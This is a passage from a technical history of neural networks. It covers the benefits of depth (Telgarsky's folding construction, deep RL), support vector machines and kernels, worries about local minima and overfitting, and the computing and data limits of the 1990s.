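Most of the debate was therefore about adding a second hidden layer, and hardly anyone was asking about ten. In *Multilayer neural networks: one or two hidden layers?* (1996), Brightwell, Kenyon and Paugam-Moisy worked out when a single hidden layer of threshold units could compute a function exactly.

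Reed and Marks also explained why such results had little influence on practice. The results concern what a network can represent, but a researcher also needs to know whether training will find the weights and whether the trained network will be accurate on new examples. Many of the results hold only for very large numbers of inputs, or require an exact answer where an approximate one would do. The functions that need depth were mostly invented to prove such results, and nobody knew whether ordinary problems resembled them.

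### Folding a line ten times

The clearest example of what many layers can do came much later. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used a function with a single input between 0 and 1. It doubles the input if it is at most 1/2. Otherwise it subtracts the input from 1 and doubles the result. Its graph is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A layer of two ReLUs and a weighted sum compute it:

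f(x) = 2 × max(0, x) − 4 × max(0, x − 1/2)

Applying f is like folding a strip of paper in half and stretching it back to its original length. Points that were equally far from the middle end up in the same place, so later layers treat them identically.

| Input | After one fold | After two folds | After three folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
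| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Four more inputs (0.15, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.85) also reach 0.8 after three folds. Anything the network does after the third fold is therefore repeated in eight places along the original line. Each fold doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph, so ten folds produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces that zigzag between 0 and 1.

A network with one hidden layer can't reuse computation like this. Each ReLU bends the graph at one point, so N of them produce at most N + 1 straight pieces. To get 1,024 pieces, the network needs at least 1,023 hidden units, while the folding network needs 20. Counting biases, the one-layer network has more than 3,000 weights, compared with 61 for the folding network.

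| Hidden layers of two ReLUs | Units in the folding network | Straight pieces | Units needed in a single hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | at least 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | at least 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | at least 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | at least 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | at least 1,023 |

Telgarsky counted two layers for each fold because he passed the weighted sum through another ReLU. That second ReLU changes nothing for inputs between 0 and 1, so one hidden layer per fold is enough.

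The shallow network also does badly when it only has to be approximately right. Suppose 1,024 evenly spaced points along the line are labelled 0 and 1 alternately. The folding network gets every point right. A network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs has at most 101 straight pieces, and each piece can cross 1/2, the threshold between the two labels, at most once. Its predicted label can therefore change only about 200 times along the line, while the true labels change 1,023 times. By Telgarsky's formula, it gets at least 20 per cent of the points wrong, compared with about half for guessing.

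The basic idea is older than this example. As Telgarsky points out, Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that circuits of AND and OR gates with few layers need exponentially many gates even to approximate parity. Telgarsky gave an elementary proof for ordinary neural networks and extended it in 2016 to a broad class of activation functions.

The zigzag's slope has magnitude 1,024 everywhere, so moving the input by a thousandth can change the output from 0 to 1. Few practical problems behave like that. Gradient descent would also have trouble finding the folding network, because each fold doubles the error signal on its way back and the gradient explodes. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, offers the intuition that depth should help with less artificial functions because deep networks build increasingly abstract representations layer by layer, which suits data with a similar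 structure.

### Why small tests missed the advantage

In the folding example, an experiment could easily miss the benefit of depth. With two hidden layers, the folding network has four units, while a network with one hidden layer needs at least three, so there is no saving to detect. The saving becomes large only with about five or more hidden layers. In the 1990s, networks that deep generally failed to train because of vanishing gradients, so experiments rarely revealed the advantage.

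The benefit of a second hidden layer can appear sooner when the layers are larger. Along a single input, two hidden layers of seven ReLUs can produce up to 64 straight pieces, while one layer of 21 can produce only 22. But the extra pieces help only if the problem needs them. Huang and Lippmann's shapes consisted of one to four convex regions, which 32 boundary lines can easily outline. De Villiers and Barnard's clusters also had fairly simple boundaries.

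*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the gap between deep and shallow networks already appears with one input, so having few inputs did not in itself rule out a benefit from depth. But with two inputs, a wide first layer needed unusually few weights. In a network with two inputs, one output and a single hidden layer, each additional hidden unit provides another boundary line and adds only four weights. A second hidden layer of 21 units after a first layer of 21 adds 462 weights to the original 85.

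A second hidden layer adds relatively few weights when a network has 784 inputs instead of two. A digit reader with one hidden layer of 100 units and ten outputs has 79,510 weights. Each extra unit in that layer adds 795 more, while a second hidden layer of 100 units adds only 10,100, or about 13 per cent. Comparing networks of equal size on two-dimensional data therefore put deeper networks at a disadvantage they would not have had on images.

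The backgammon result is harder to explain, since those networks had 459 inputs and a complicated problem to solve. Extra layers most likely didn't help because there was too little data. A network with 24 hidden units had about 11,000 weights, and the training set had 3,202 positions. Accuracy on the test positions stopped improving after 10 to 20 passes through the training set, while accuracy on the training positions kept rising. Tesauro and Sejnowski thought this might be a sign of overtraining. A larger network would have had even more freedom to fit the training examples.

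Tesauro and Sejnowski also gave the network eight precomputed features besides the raw position, such as the probability that the opponent could hit an exposed piece. They suspected that the network would struggle to learn this probability, because it can depend on 30 or more pieces of information at once. Deep networks are supposed to be good at building up such features, so supplying them probably reduced the benefit of adding layers. Vanishing gradients may also have contributed to the poor result with three hidden layers, but Tesauro and Sejnowski reported that result only in passing and did not look for the cause.

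When a deeper network did no better, experimenters had no way to tell whether the problem didn't need depth or gradient descent had failed to use it. The bad local minima reported in 1993 were a hint that training was at fault. But in either case, the advice to someone choosing a network that year was to use one hidden layer.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers kept using shallow networks long after image and language researchers had switched to deep ones. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, by trial and error, usually with a reward for success. When the robot's state was a short list of numbers, such as the positions and speeds of its joints, researchers typically used networks of two to five layers. Deeper networks had brought little benefit or made results worse.

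In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) obtained large gains from depth on ten simulated tasks, in which an agent had to reach a given goal by walking, finding its way through a maze or moving objects with a robot arm. They measured depth by counting only the fully connected layers in the main body of the network, which is close to the number of hidden layers, and scored the agent by how many of 1,000 time steps it spent near the goal.

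Networks of up to 64 layers scored two to five times as high as four-layer networks on the robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times as high in some long mazes and more than 50 times as high on tasks with a simulated human body. The largest ratios partly reflect how badly the four-layer networks did. But the deeper networks also behaved differently. With four layers the simulated human fell over or threw itself towards the goal, while with 16 it walked there upright. In one maze, a 256-layer network learned to vault over a wall in its way.

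Improvement often came in jumps. Scores rose sharply at eight layers in one maze, but not until 64 in another. Someone who went from four layers to five or six in the second maze could reasonably have concluded that adding layers was useless.

Doubling the depth from four layers to eight, with 256 units in each, also beat every wider four-layer network in all three environments tested, including networks with 2,048 units per layer and roughly thirty times as many weights. The advantage was largest for the simulated human, which had 268 inputs, and smaller for the tasks with 29 and 17 inputs. This fits the idea that having few inputs makes the benefit of depth harder to see, though three environments is a small sample.

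The gains depended on residual connections, normalisation and a smooth relative of the ReLU called Swish, none of which was standard in the 1990s. They also depended on fast simulation on graphics processors, which provided plenty of experience to learn from, and on the learning method. Wang and colleagues used contrastive learning, in which the network learns to tell whether a state and a goal come from the same attempt. With temporal-difference methods, the family that includes Tesauro's backgammon learner, performance stopped improving at four layers and sometimes got worse beyond that.

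Even with contrastive learning, depth brought little benefit when the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded data instead of gathering its own, and four-layer networks often did best.

Wang and colleagues also investigated why depth helped when the agent did gather its own data. They trained three networks side by side. One explored and recorded its experience, and the other two, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that record. When the explorer was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the explorer was shallow, it covered too little of the environment, and both learners did badly. Depth helped only when the data were varied enough, and in these tasks only a deep network could collect such data.

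## The case that other methods were better, and the fear of local minima

By the late 1990s, the support vector machine (SVM) was an attractive alternative to a neural network for sorting examples into classes. It often made fewer errors than a network with one or two hidden layers. In his 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton recalls that SVMs took less expertise to use, produced repeatable results and had a much better theory.

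The SVM came out of one of the strongest neural-network groups in the world. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls comparing neural networks with kernel methods in Paris in 1989. Kernel methods classify a new example by its similarity to stored ones. In the 1990s she worked at Bell Labs in Larry Jackel's group, alongside Vladimir Vapnik, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. She dates the real invention of the SVM to 1991, when her colleague Bernhard Boser decided to program one of Vapnik's algorithms.

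### The widest margin

Suppose the examples of two classes are points on a sheet of paper. If one straight line separates them, so do many others, and Rosenblatt's learning rule for the perceptron stops at the first one it reaches. An SVM uses the line with the largest margin, which is the width of the empty strip around the line. This choice leaves the most room for new examples that differ slightly from the old ones.

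Label the two classes +1 and −1. The sign of w·x + b, the weighted sum plus its bias, gives the class. Training solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

Here yᵢ is the label of example i, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the smallest weights that meet the conditions give the widest strip.

With a single input, suppose the −1 examples are at 0 and 1 and the +1 examples are at 3 and 5. The smallest weight that meets the conditions is 1, with a bias of −2. The boundary is then at 2 and the strip runs from 1 to 3. The support vectors are the examples at 1 and 3, because only they lie on the edges of the strip. Moving the example at 5 to 50 would not change the weight or the bias.

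Real data often can't be separated by a flat boundary, and Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to such data. They wanted to misclassify as few training examples as possible, but that problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They therefore let each example violate its condition, with a penalty that grows with the size of the violation and is scaled by a constant, C.

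### The kernel trick

A flat boundary can't solve exclusive-or. Cortes and Vapnik used a remedy like Rosenblatt's layer of fixed units, but on a much larger scale. They described each input by a list of fixed features, such as the products of every pair of pixels, and looked for a flat boundary in the space of those features. For 200 inputs, the products of up to four or five at a time may require a billion features.

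*A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) showed how to avoid computing the features. The best w is always a weighted sum of the support vectors, so the program needs the features only to calculate dot products, which means multiplying matching entries of two lists and adding the results. A kernel is a function that gives the dot product of two feature lists directly from the original inputs.

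An input of two numbers can be given three features: the square of the first number, √2 times the product of the two, and the square of the second. For the inputs x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 4), the feature lists are (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 12√2, 16), and their dot product is 9 + 48 + 64 = 121. The kernel (x·z)² gives the same answer without computing the features, since x·z is 11 and 11² is 121. For a 256-pixel image and products of up to seven pixels, the feature list has about 10¹⁶ entries, but the kernel needs only 256 multiplications, their sum and a seventh power.

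A kernel classifier can compute exclusive-or without hidden units. Suppose the two input values are written as −1 and +1, and the kernel is K(x, z) = (x·z + 1)². The kernel equals 9 when x and z are the same pattern and 1 when they differ. The classifier multiplies a new input's kernel value with each of the four training patterns by 1/8 if that training pattern's class is +1 and by −1/8 if it is −1, then adds the results. The sign of the sum gives the class. A pattern of class +1 scores (9 + 1 − 1 − 1)/8 = 1, and a pattern of class −1 scores −1.

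### Why there is only one optimum

With a kernel, training means finding one number αᵢ for each example, which is the weight of that example in the final sum:

maximise Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ), with every αᵢ between 0 and C and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0

The number of features appears nowhere in this problem, which is the margin problem in another form.

The problem is convex, as its original form shows. If two settings of w and b both meet all the conditions, so does every point on the straight line between them, because each condition only limits a weighted sum of w and b. If one setting has a smaller ‖w‖, even a small step from the worse setting towards the better one reduces ‖w‖, so the worse setting is not a local minimum.

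The same argument fails for a neural network. Swapping two hidden units, together with their weights, leaves the output unchanged, so every good setting of the weights has an equally good counterpart. Averaging the two settings gives both hidden units identical weights, so the network in effect loses a unit. Good settings are therefore separated by worse ones.

Boser and his co-authors wrote that "there are no local minima" in their optimization problem. They considered the unique solution an important advantage over methods whose result depends on the starting conditions or on other settings that are difficult to control. Training was also quick, taking less than five minutes on a workstation to find each boundary from several thousand examples.

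### Fewer choices to make

Anyone who trained a neural network had to make many decisions that no theory settled. For LeNet-5, the best-known convolutional network from Bell Labs, the designers scaled the tanh units to run between −1.7159 and 1.7159 and chose by hand which of the 6 groups of units in one layer fed which of the 16 groups in a later one. They drew the target outputs as small pictures of the characters and lowered the learning rate in planned stages over 20 passes through the data.

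In 2003 Simard and colleagues complained of a "confusing plethora" of network methods. Their own simple network did without several complications, including momentum, weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights) and separate learning rates for different parts of the network. Their paper came eight years after Cortes and Vapnik's, so somebody choosing a method in the 1990s had no such simple recipe.

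An SVM has a unique solution only after its user has chosen a kernel and the constant C, but the choice often made little difference. Cortes and Vapnik trained SVMs on 7,300 digits from American mail, using polynomial kernels of different degrees, where the degree is the largest number of pixels multiplied together.

| Degree | Features | Average support vectors per digit class | Error on 2,000 test digits |
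|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 200 | 12.0 per cent |
| 2 | about 33,000 | 127 | 4.7 per cent |
| 3 | about 1 million | 148 | 4.4 per cent |
| 5 | about 10¹² | 175 | 4.3 per cent |
| 7 | about 10¹⁶ | 190 | 4.3 per cent |

Going from degree 3 to degree 7 multiplied the number of features by about ten billion without making the test error worse. The best network with one hidden layer had an error of 6.6 per cent on the same digits, and LeNet-1, an early convolutional network, had 5.1 per cent. People misread 2.5 per cent. The SVMs misread only about 16 fewer digits than LeNet-1, and it helped them somewhat that Cortes and Vapnik had first centred, straightened and smoothed the images.

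### Vapnik's bounds

Vapnik's theory was about how well a low training error predicts performance on new examples. His *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* distinguished empirical risk minimisation, which picks the function with the lowest training error, from structural risk minimisation, which also accounts for how flexible the functions are.

His measure of flexibility was the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis). It is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can divide into two classes in every possible way. For straight lines on a sheet of paper it is 3, since no line can solve exclusive-or on four points. A common form of the bound holds with probability 1 − η for n training examples and a VC dimension of h:

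test error ≤ training error + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)) / n]

A flat boundary on images of 784 pixels has a VC dimension of 785. With 60,000 examples and η = 0.05, the square root is 0.28, so the test error is at most 28 percentage points above the training error. This guarantee is valid but weak. If the VC dimension equals the number of examples, the square root exceeds 1 and the bound gives no information. The VC dimension of a network can equal or exceed its number of weights, so a network with more weights than examples had no guarantee of this kind.

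An SVM with 10¹⁶ features would seem far more likely to overfit, but a wide margin limits its flexibility. *Prior Knowledge in Support Vector Kernels* explains that keeping ‖w‖ small controls the VC dimension. If every example lies within distance R of the centre, the VC dimension is at most about R²‖w‖² + 1, however many features there are.

Another bound on the error is easier to derive. Suppose one training example is removed, and the machine is retrained and then tested on it. If the example was not a support vector, the boundary doesn't move and the machine classifies it correctly. Only support vectors can cause errors, so the expected error on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. In Cortes and Vapnik's experiment with 60,000 digits, the SVM that separated nines from the rest had 2,765 support vectors, which gives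 a limit of 4.6 per cent. It misclassified 0.63 per cent of the test digits. The bound strictly applies to averages over many training sets and to data that a boundary can separate without errors, but it held in all their experiments.

Neither bound predicted the actual error closely, but they gave a reason to expect that a machine with billions of features could work. Nobody had a comparable argument for large neural networks.

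### The MNIST digits

The longest-running comparison used MNIST, a set of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. The Bell Labs group made it by remixing two American government collections, one written by census employees and the other by high-school students. The mixing mattered because the students' digits were harder to read, and Vapnik's theory assumes that the training and test examples come from the same source. LeCun kept a public list of results in *MNIST handwritten digit database*. The table shows some of the main ones, including the result Cortes and Vapnik reported in 1995.

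| Classifier | Year | Use made of knowledge about images | Test error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, one hidden layer of 300 units | 1998 | none | 4.7 |
| Network, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units | 1998 | none | 3.05 |
| SVM, degree 4 | 1995 | none | 1.1 |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | convolution | 0.95 |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | convolution, distorted copies of the digits | 0.8 |
| SVM, degree 9 | 1998 | distorted copies | 0.8 |
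| Three convolutional networks combined | 1998 | convolution, distorted copies | 0.7 |
| SVM, degree 9 | 2002 | straightened digits, shifted copies | 0.56 |
| Simard and colleagues' convolutional network | 2003 | convolution, distorted copies | 0.4 |

The SVM's advantage was greatest when no special knowledge of images was built in. It made about a quarter as many errors as the network with one hidden layer, and it would have done just as well if the pixels had been scrambled in the same way in every image, so this was the comparison that mattered to anyone whose data were not pictures. Part of the gap came from poor training of the networks. In 2003 Simard's team trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units using a different measure of error and got an error rate of 1.6 per cent on the plain images, which was still worse than the SVM of 1995.

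Support vector machines and neural networks performed similarly when knowledge of images was built into both. In *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines*, DeCoste and Schölkopf (2002) reported the lowest error so far, but their method misclassified only about 14 fewer test digits than the combined networks of 1998. Chance alone would change the number of errors by about ten.

The convolutional networks needed less computation to run. An ordinary SVM needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to read one digit, while LeNet-5 needed about 400,000. A modified SVM came within a factor of two of LeNet-5's number of operations but was slightly less accurate than the ordinary SVM. The kernel values for 60,000 examples also fill a table of 3.6 billion entries, and doubling the examples quadruples the table, although training programs could process the data in portions. But LeNet-5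 took two or three days to train on a 200 MHz processor.

### Other subjects, other rivals

Researchers soon used SVMs beyond digit recognition. In 1998 Burges listed applications to object recognition, speaker identification, face detection, text classification and charmed quark detection.

Other statistical methods were also spreading. According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks had changed how AI researchers represented uncertain knowledge, and statistical models of word sequences had replaced hand-written rules in language processing by about 1992. By the end of the 1990s, products built on such models transcribed continuous speech on home computers. A speech researcher in 1999 would have needed strong evidence to replace a working system with a neural network.

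In his lecture, Hinton said this preference made sense for some problems but not others. When data have fewer than about 100 dimensions, a lot of noise and a simple underlying structure, the main difficulty is telling structure from noise, and in 2012 he still recommended trying an SVM. Images and speech have far more dimensions, and their structure is too complicated for a simple model. For these, a program has to learn good features, but an SVM's features are fixed. Hinton called SVMs a clever reincarnation of perceptrons because they have only one layer of adjustable weights.

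SVM designers could build some of the missing structure into the kernel. *Prior Knowledge in Support Vector Kernels* describes kernels that account for which pixels are near each other, much as a convolutional network does. But people had to design these kernels by hand, and MNIST was too easy to show how much that mattered.

### The bet of 1995

Jackel and Vapnik made a bet in 1995, and Hinton shows the document in his lecture. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with conditions and bounds, explaining why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, and added that he would still win if he worked out the explanation himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

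According to Hinton, both men were wrong. No such theory existed in 2000, and Simard's team set the MNIST record with a backpropagation network two years before Vapnik's deadline. Jackel's bet reflects a gap in understanding at the time. People had seen big networks work but could not explain why, and in particular why gradient descent did not stop in a poor local minimum and why networks with so many weights did not overfit.

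### The fear of local minima

In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved the theoretical result that most encouraged pessimism. They showed that, for a network with any number of inputs but only two hidden threshold units and one threshold output, deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples perfectly is NP-complete. If, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, no training method can quickly find perfect weights in every case.

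But the proof concerns the worst case, with examples chosen to encode a difficult puzzle, and real data may be much easier. It also applies only to finding a perfect fit, which practical users did not need. Cortes and Vapnik faced a similar obstacle and replaced the hard problem with an easier one. Blum and Rivest themselves gave an example in which training a small network was hard but switching to a richer kind of network made it easy.

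Users of neural networks seldom worried about local minima. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, quoted several claims from the literature that local minima were rare or harmless, as well as the statistician Leo Breiman's remark that hardly anyone in the field seemed concerned about them. They tested the claims on a problem whose best possible result they knew. They made a network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and random weights, and recorded its outputs for 2,000 random input vectors. They then trained new networks with 10 to 50 hidden units on these examples, training each size ten times from different starting weights.

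Every new network had at least as many hidden units as the original, so each could have reached zero error, but none did. The networks with 40 hidden units came closest on average, although 10 would have been enough. The results became much worse when the researchers made the original network's function more complicated by enlarging its weights. Gradient descent therefore missed the optimum, as the sceptics feared, but extra units helped it get closer. Lawrence and his co-authors cautioned that gradient descent can also slow down on a plateau, a nearly flat region with no local minimum.

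A small example shows why extra units can help. Suppose a network has one input, equal to 1, and one hidden ReLU, whose output is also the network's output. The target is 1, so a weight of 1 would be perfect. If the weight starts negative, the unit outputs 0 and still does after any small enough change to the weight, so gradient descent is stuck. If the starting weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens in half of all runs. If the network instead adds the outputs of several such units, gradient descent with small steps reaches the target as long as at least one weight starts positive. Every weight starts negative in only about one run in a thousand with 10 units, and one in a million with 20.

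Yann Dauphin and colleagues offered a more general argument in 2014. A point where the gradient is zero is a minimum if the error surface curves upward in every direction, and a saddle point, like a mountain pass, if it curves upward in some directions and downward in others. If each direction were equally likely to curve either way, a point with zero gradient in a network of 10 weights would be a minimum once in 1,024 cases. With 1,000 weights, the chance would be about one in 10³⁰¹.

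The directions are not really independent, and downward curves become rarer as the error falls. Dauphin's team found this pattern in small networks trained on digits and photographs. Saddle points still slow training, because the gradient near them is small. In the 1990s, a researcher who saw the error stop falling could easily have blamed a local minimum when the program was only crossing a flat region.

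In 2015 Anna Choromanska and colleagues trained many networks of several sizes, each with one hidden layer, on scaled-down MNIST images. The small networks ended with widely varying test errors, while nearly all the large ones ended with similar, low errors. The researchers explained this with mathematics from the physics of disordered magnets, but they had to assume that many quantities inside the network are independent. That is not true of real networks, so the experiment is better evidence than the theory.

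Bad local minima do exist. Peter Auer, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1996 that even for a single sigmoid unit, the number of local minima can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In 2018 Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir proved that networks of 6 to 20 ReLUs can have poor local minima even when a network of the same size produced the data. Training often ended in one, but much less often when the network had a few more hidden units than the task required.

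The fear of local minima was therefore reasonable for the small networks that most people trained in the 1990s, and it fits the results of the 1993 experiments with two hidden layers, but people were wrong to expect larger networks to be worse.

### The fear of overfitting

The usual rule was that a network should have fewer weights than training examples. A weighted sum with as many adjustable numbers as examples can usually fit them exactly, including their errors, so the rule seemed like common sense. Lawrence and his co-authors reported a belief at Carnegie Mellon University that each weight could comfortably store 1.5 bits of information, and that a network with more weights than this allowed would tend to memorise the data.

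They tested the rule by training networks to recognise 10 people from photographs of their faces. They used five training images of each person, 50 in all, and another 50 images for testing. The smallest network had 7,810 weights, 156 times the number of training images. The largest had 18,210, or 364 times the number, and it had the lowest test error. Training all the networks for twice as long made no significant difference.

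This was one small dataset, and the researchers did not recommend oversized networks in general. They argued that a larger network may generalise better if it is easier to train, and expected the advantage to disappear if somebody trained the small network enough times to find its best weights. But their results show that the number of weights was a poor guide to how well a network would generalise. They also cited Peter Bartlett's 1996 proof that the number of examples needed to avoid overfitting can depend on the size of the weights rather than on how many there are.

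Gradient descent tends to keep weights small if it starts near zero. Suppose a unit has two inputs and no activation function, and its only training example has inputs (1, 1) and a target of 2. Because there are more weights than examples, many solutions fit perfectly: any two weights that add up to 2 will do, including 100 and −98. Starting from zero, gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, so it stops at 1 and 1, the smallest weights that fit. For a new input of (1, 0.9), these weights give 1.9, a sensible answer, while 100 and −98 give 11.8.

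An SVM also picks the smallest weights that meet its conditions. In 2018 Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that if the classes are separable, gradient descent on a classifier with a single layer of weights, using a common measure of error, gradually approaches the same maximum-margin boundary that an SVM finds. This happens even though gradient descent isn't set up to maximize the margin.

Larger experiments later made the old rule untenable. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct labels of 50,000 small photographs with random ones, and a standard image network still learned to reproduce every label. It could only guess the labels of new photographs, because the random labels had no relation to the images. Trained on the correct labels, the same kind of network classified most new photographs correctly. Any measure based only on the network's flexibility has the same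 value in both cases, so it can't explain why one network generalised and the other didn't.

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a related pattern, double descent, in 2019. As a model grows, its test error may first fall and then rise, as classical theory predicts. The error peaks where the model has barely enough capacity to fit all its training examples. At that point few solutions fit, and they may require extreme weights. In larger models many solutions fit, training can settle on one with small weights, and the test error falls again. A researcher who stopped adding units at the peak would have seen only what classical theory predicts. The peak does not always appear, and limiting the weights can remove it.

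Some of today's large networks have fewer weights than training examples. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind described in 2022, had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion words and word fragments, so it satisfied the old rule.

### What current theory can explain

Classical theory works best for simple, convex models with few parameters, and neural networks optimise and generalise better than it can guarantee or explain. Researchers now have partial explanations for both of these old puzzles. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that a theory is emerging, though it acknowledges that understanding "remains primitive".

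The clearest results are for simplified cases. Mathematicians can fully describe how deep networks learn if every unit is linear, and they can describe some networks in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. In one version of this limit, each weight barely moves during training, so the output changes almost in proportion to the changes in the weights. Training is then a convex problem, and the network behaves like a kernel method. This explains how a huge network can reach zero training error without getting stuck. But the features of such a network hardly change, so this limit leaves out feature learning, which Hinton considered the main advantage of networks over SVMs.

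Researchers have also found simple laws for how test error falls as networks and datasets grow, and methods for carrying settings such as the learning rate from a small network to a large one. These remove some of the hand tuning that put people off neural networks in the 1990s.

Simon and his co-authors want a theory that accurately predicts typical behaviour, and they give this priority over worst-case guarantees. They do not expect it to supply the kind of bound Jackel had in mind. The main obstacle is complexity, since researchers can measure every weight and gradient in a network but have no simple description of real data such as photographs and text. Engineers still rely on training methods found largely by trial and error.

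## The case that computers and datasets were too small

By 1989 researchers had backpropagation, stochastic gradient descent and convolutional networks, and a group at Bell Labs had combined the three to read real handwriting. On this explanation, researchers lacked little besides faster computers and more data. A network big enough for photographs needed a faster computer than anyone had and more than a million labelled examples, which nobody had collected. Researchers could train only small networks, so they judged the method by what small networks could do. In 2012 a network of the same general design as the Bell Labs one, but with about 6,000 times as many weights, won the ImageNet contest.

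### Reading postcodes in 1989

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues used 7,291 images of handwritten digits for training and 2,007 for testing, each 16 by 16 pixels. The digits came from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York.

Their network had three hidden layers. The first contained 12 groups of 64 units. Each unit took its input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and all the units in a group used the same 25 weights, so each group detected one feature anywhere in the image. The second layer combined these features in the same way. The third had 30 units, each connected to every unit in the second, and fed ten outputs. The network had 64,660 connections, but because units shared weights, it had only 9,760 numbers to learn.

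Training took 23 passes through the images, or 167,693 presentations, and three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 10 of the training digits and 102 of the test digits (5.0 per cent). A network with one ordinary hidden layer of 40 units and a similar number of weights misread 8.1 per cent of the test digits.

LeCun and colleagues remarked that training time had grown far less than experiments on small artificial problems suggested it would. Tesauro and Janssens had needed to show a network each pattern about 2,000 times to teach it parity with eight inputs. LeCun's digit reader had 256 inputs but needed only 23 passes through its training data, probably because similarities among real digits help a network learn in a way that parity patterns don't.

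### From envelopes to cheques

The group soon cut the network down to 2,578 adjustable weights, and this smaller design became known as LeNet-1. It suited the few thousand digits they had. When the 60,000 digits of MNIST became available, larger networks did better. LeNet-1 had an error rate of 1.7 per cent on MNIST, compared with 1.1 per cent for LeNet-4, which had about 17,000 weights, and 0.95 per cent for LeNet-5, which had about 60,000.

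LeCun, Bottou and colleagues wrote in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998) that they had not considered building LeNet-5 in 1989 because it would have needed several weeks of training and more data than existed. They also trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, and the trend suggested that more than 60,000 would lower the error further.

LeNet-5 became part of a system that read the amounts on cheques. Its designers first trained it on 500,000 images of characters. On 646 printed business cheques, the system read 82 per cent correctly, misread 1 per cent and rejected 17 per cent. The previous system had also misread 1 per cent but had rejected 31 per cent. LeCun and his co-authors gave a bigger network and more data as one of three main reasons for the improvement. The manufacturer NCR built the system into its cheque-reading machines, which American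 banks used from June 1996 to read millions of cheques a day.

Running a trained network took little computing power. In 1989 an off-the-shelf signal-processing board in a personal computer could classify more than 30 digits a second. Limited computing power hardly affected banks that used finished networks, but it held back researchers who wanted to train larger ones.

### Processors, neural chips and graphics cards

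Most of the computation in a neural network consists of weighted sums, a form of matrix multiplication, and the sums for units in the same layer don't depend on one another. A machine with 800 simple calculators could therefore compute a layer of 800 units at once.

Ordinary processors of the time worked through the units more or less one after another. They fetched the weights from memory through a single channel, which often took longer than the arithmetic. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. The 635,200 weights of a digit reader with 800 hidden units take up 2.5 megabytes. If, for each digit, the processor reads the weights once on the forward pass and once on the backward pass and then writes the new values, one pass through 60,000 digits moves about 450 gigabytes.

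Some researchers argued in the 1980s that neural networks needed massively parallel machines, and several groups built special hardware. *The Hardware Lottery* explains why none of it lasted. The Connection Machine of 1985 was parallel but designed for logic programming, and the company that made it went bankrupt after losing its DARPA funding. Bell Labs made a chip in 1991 that ran neural networks directly, and Intel and the Nestor Corporation developed another a few years later. Such chips were expensive to redesign and had no mass market. Ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, so a special chip soon lost its advantage. Chips made for LeNet-5's predecessors could read more than 1,000 characters a second, but by 1998 LeCun and colleagues expected ordinary computers to make such chips "quickly obsolete".

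The hardware that eventually worked was the graphics processor (GPU), which was developed for video games. A GPU applies the same simple operations to many pixels at once, which is close to what a layer of units requires, and gamers were paying for its development. Researchers began running neural networks on GPUs around 2004, but at first they had to rewrite each calculation as a series of drawing operations, and the gains were modest. In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, a language similar to C that made general programming possible. As an example of the difference, Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

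Hooker calls this a hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. This explains well why cheap parallel computing reached neural networks so late, since nobody had designed it for them. But she goes too far in writing that ordinary processors made it impossible to train networks with multiple layers. Hardware limited the size of networks more than their depth, and the digit reader of 1989 had three hidden layers and trained on a workstation. She also argues that LISP suited symbolic AI and was cumbersome for neural networks, but the Bell Labs group wrote its training software in its own dialect of LISP.

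### Deep plain networks on a graphics card

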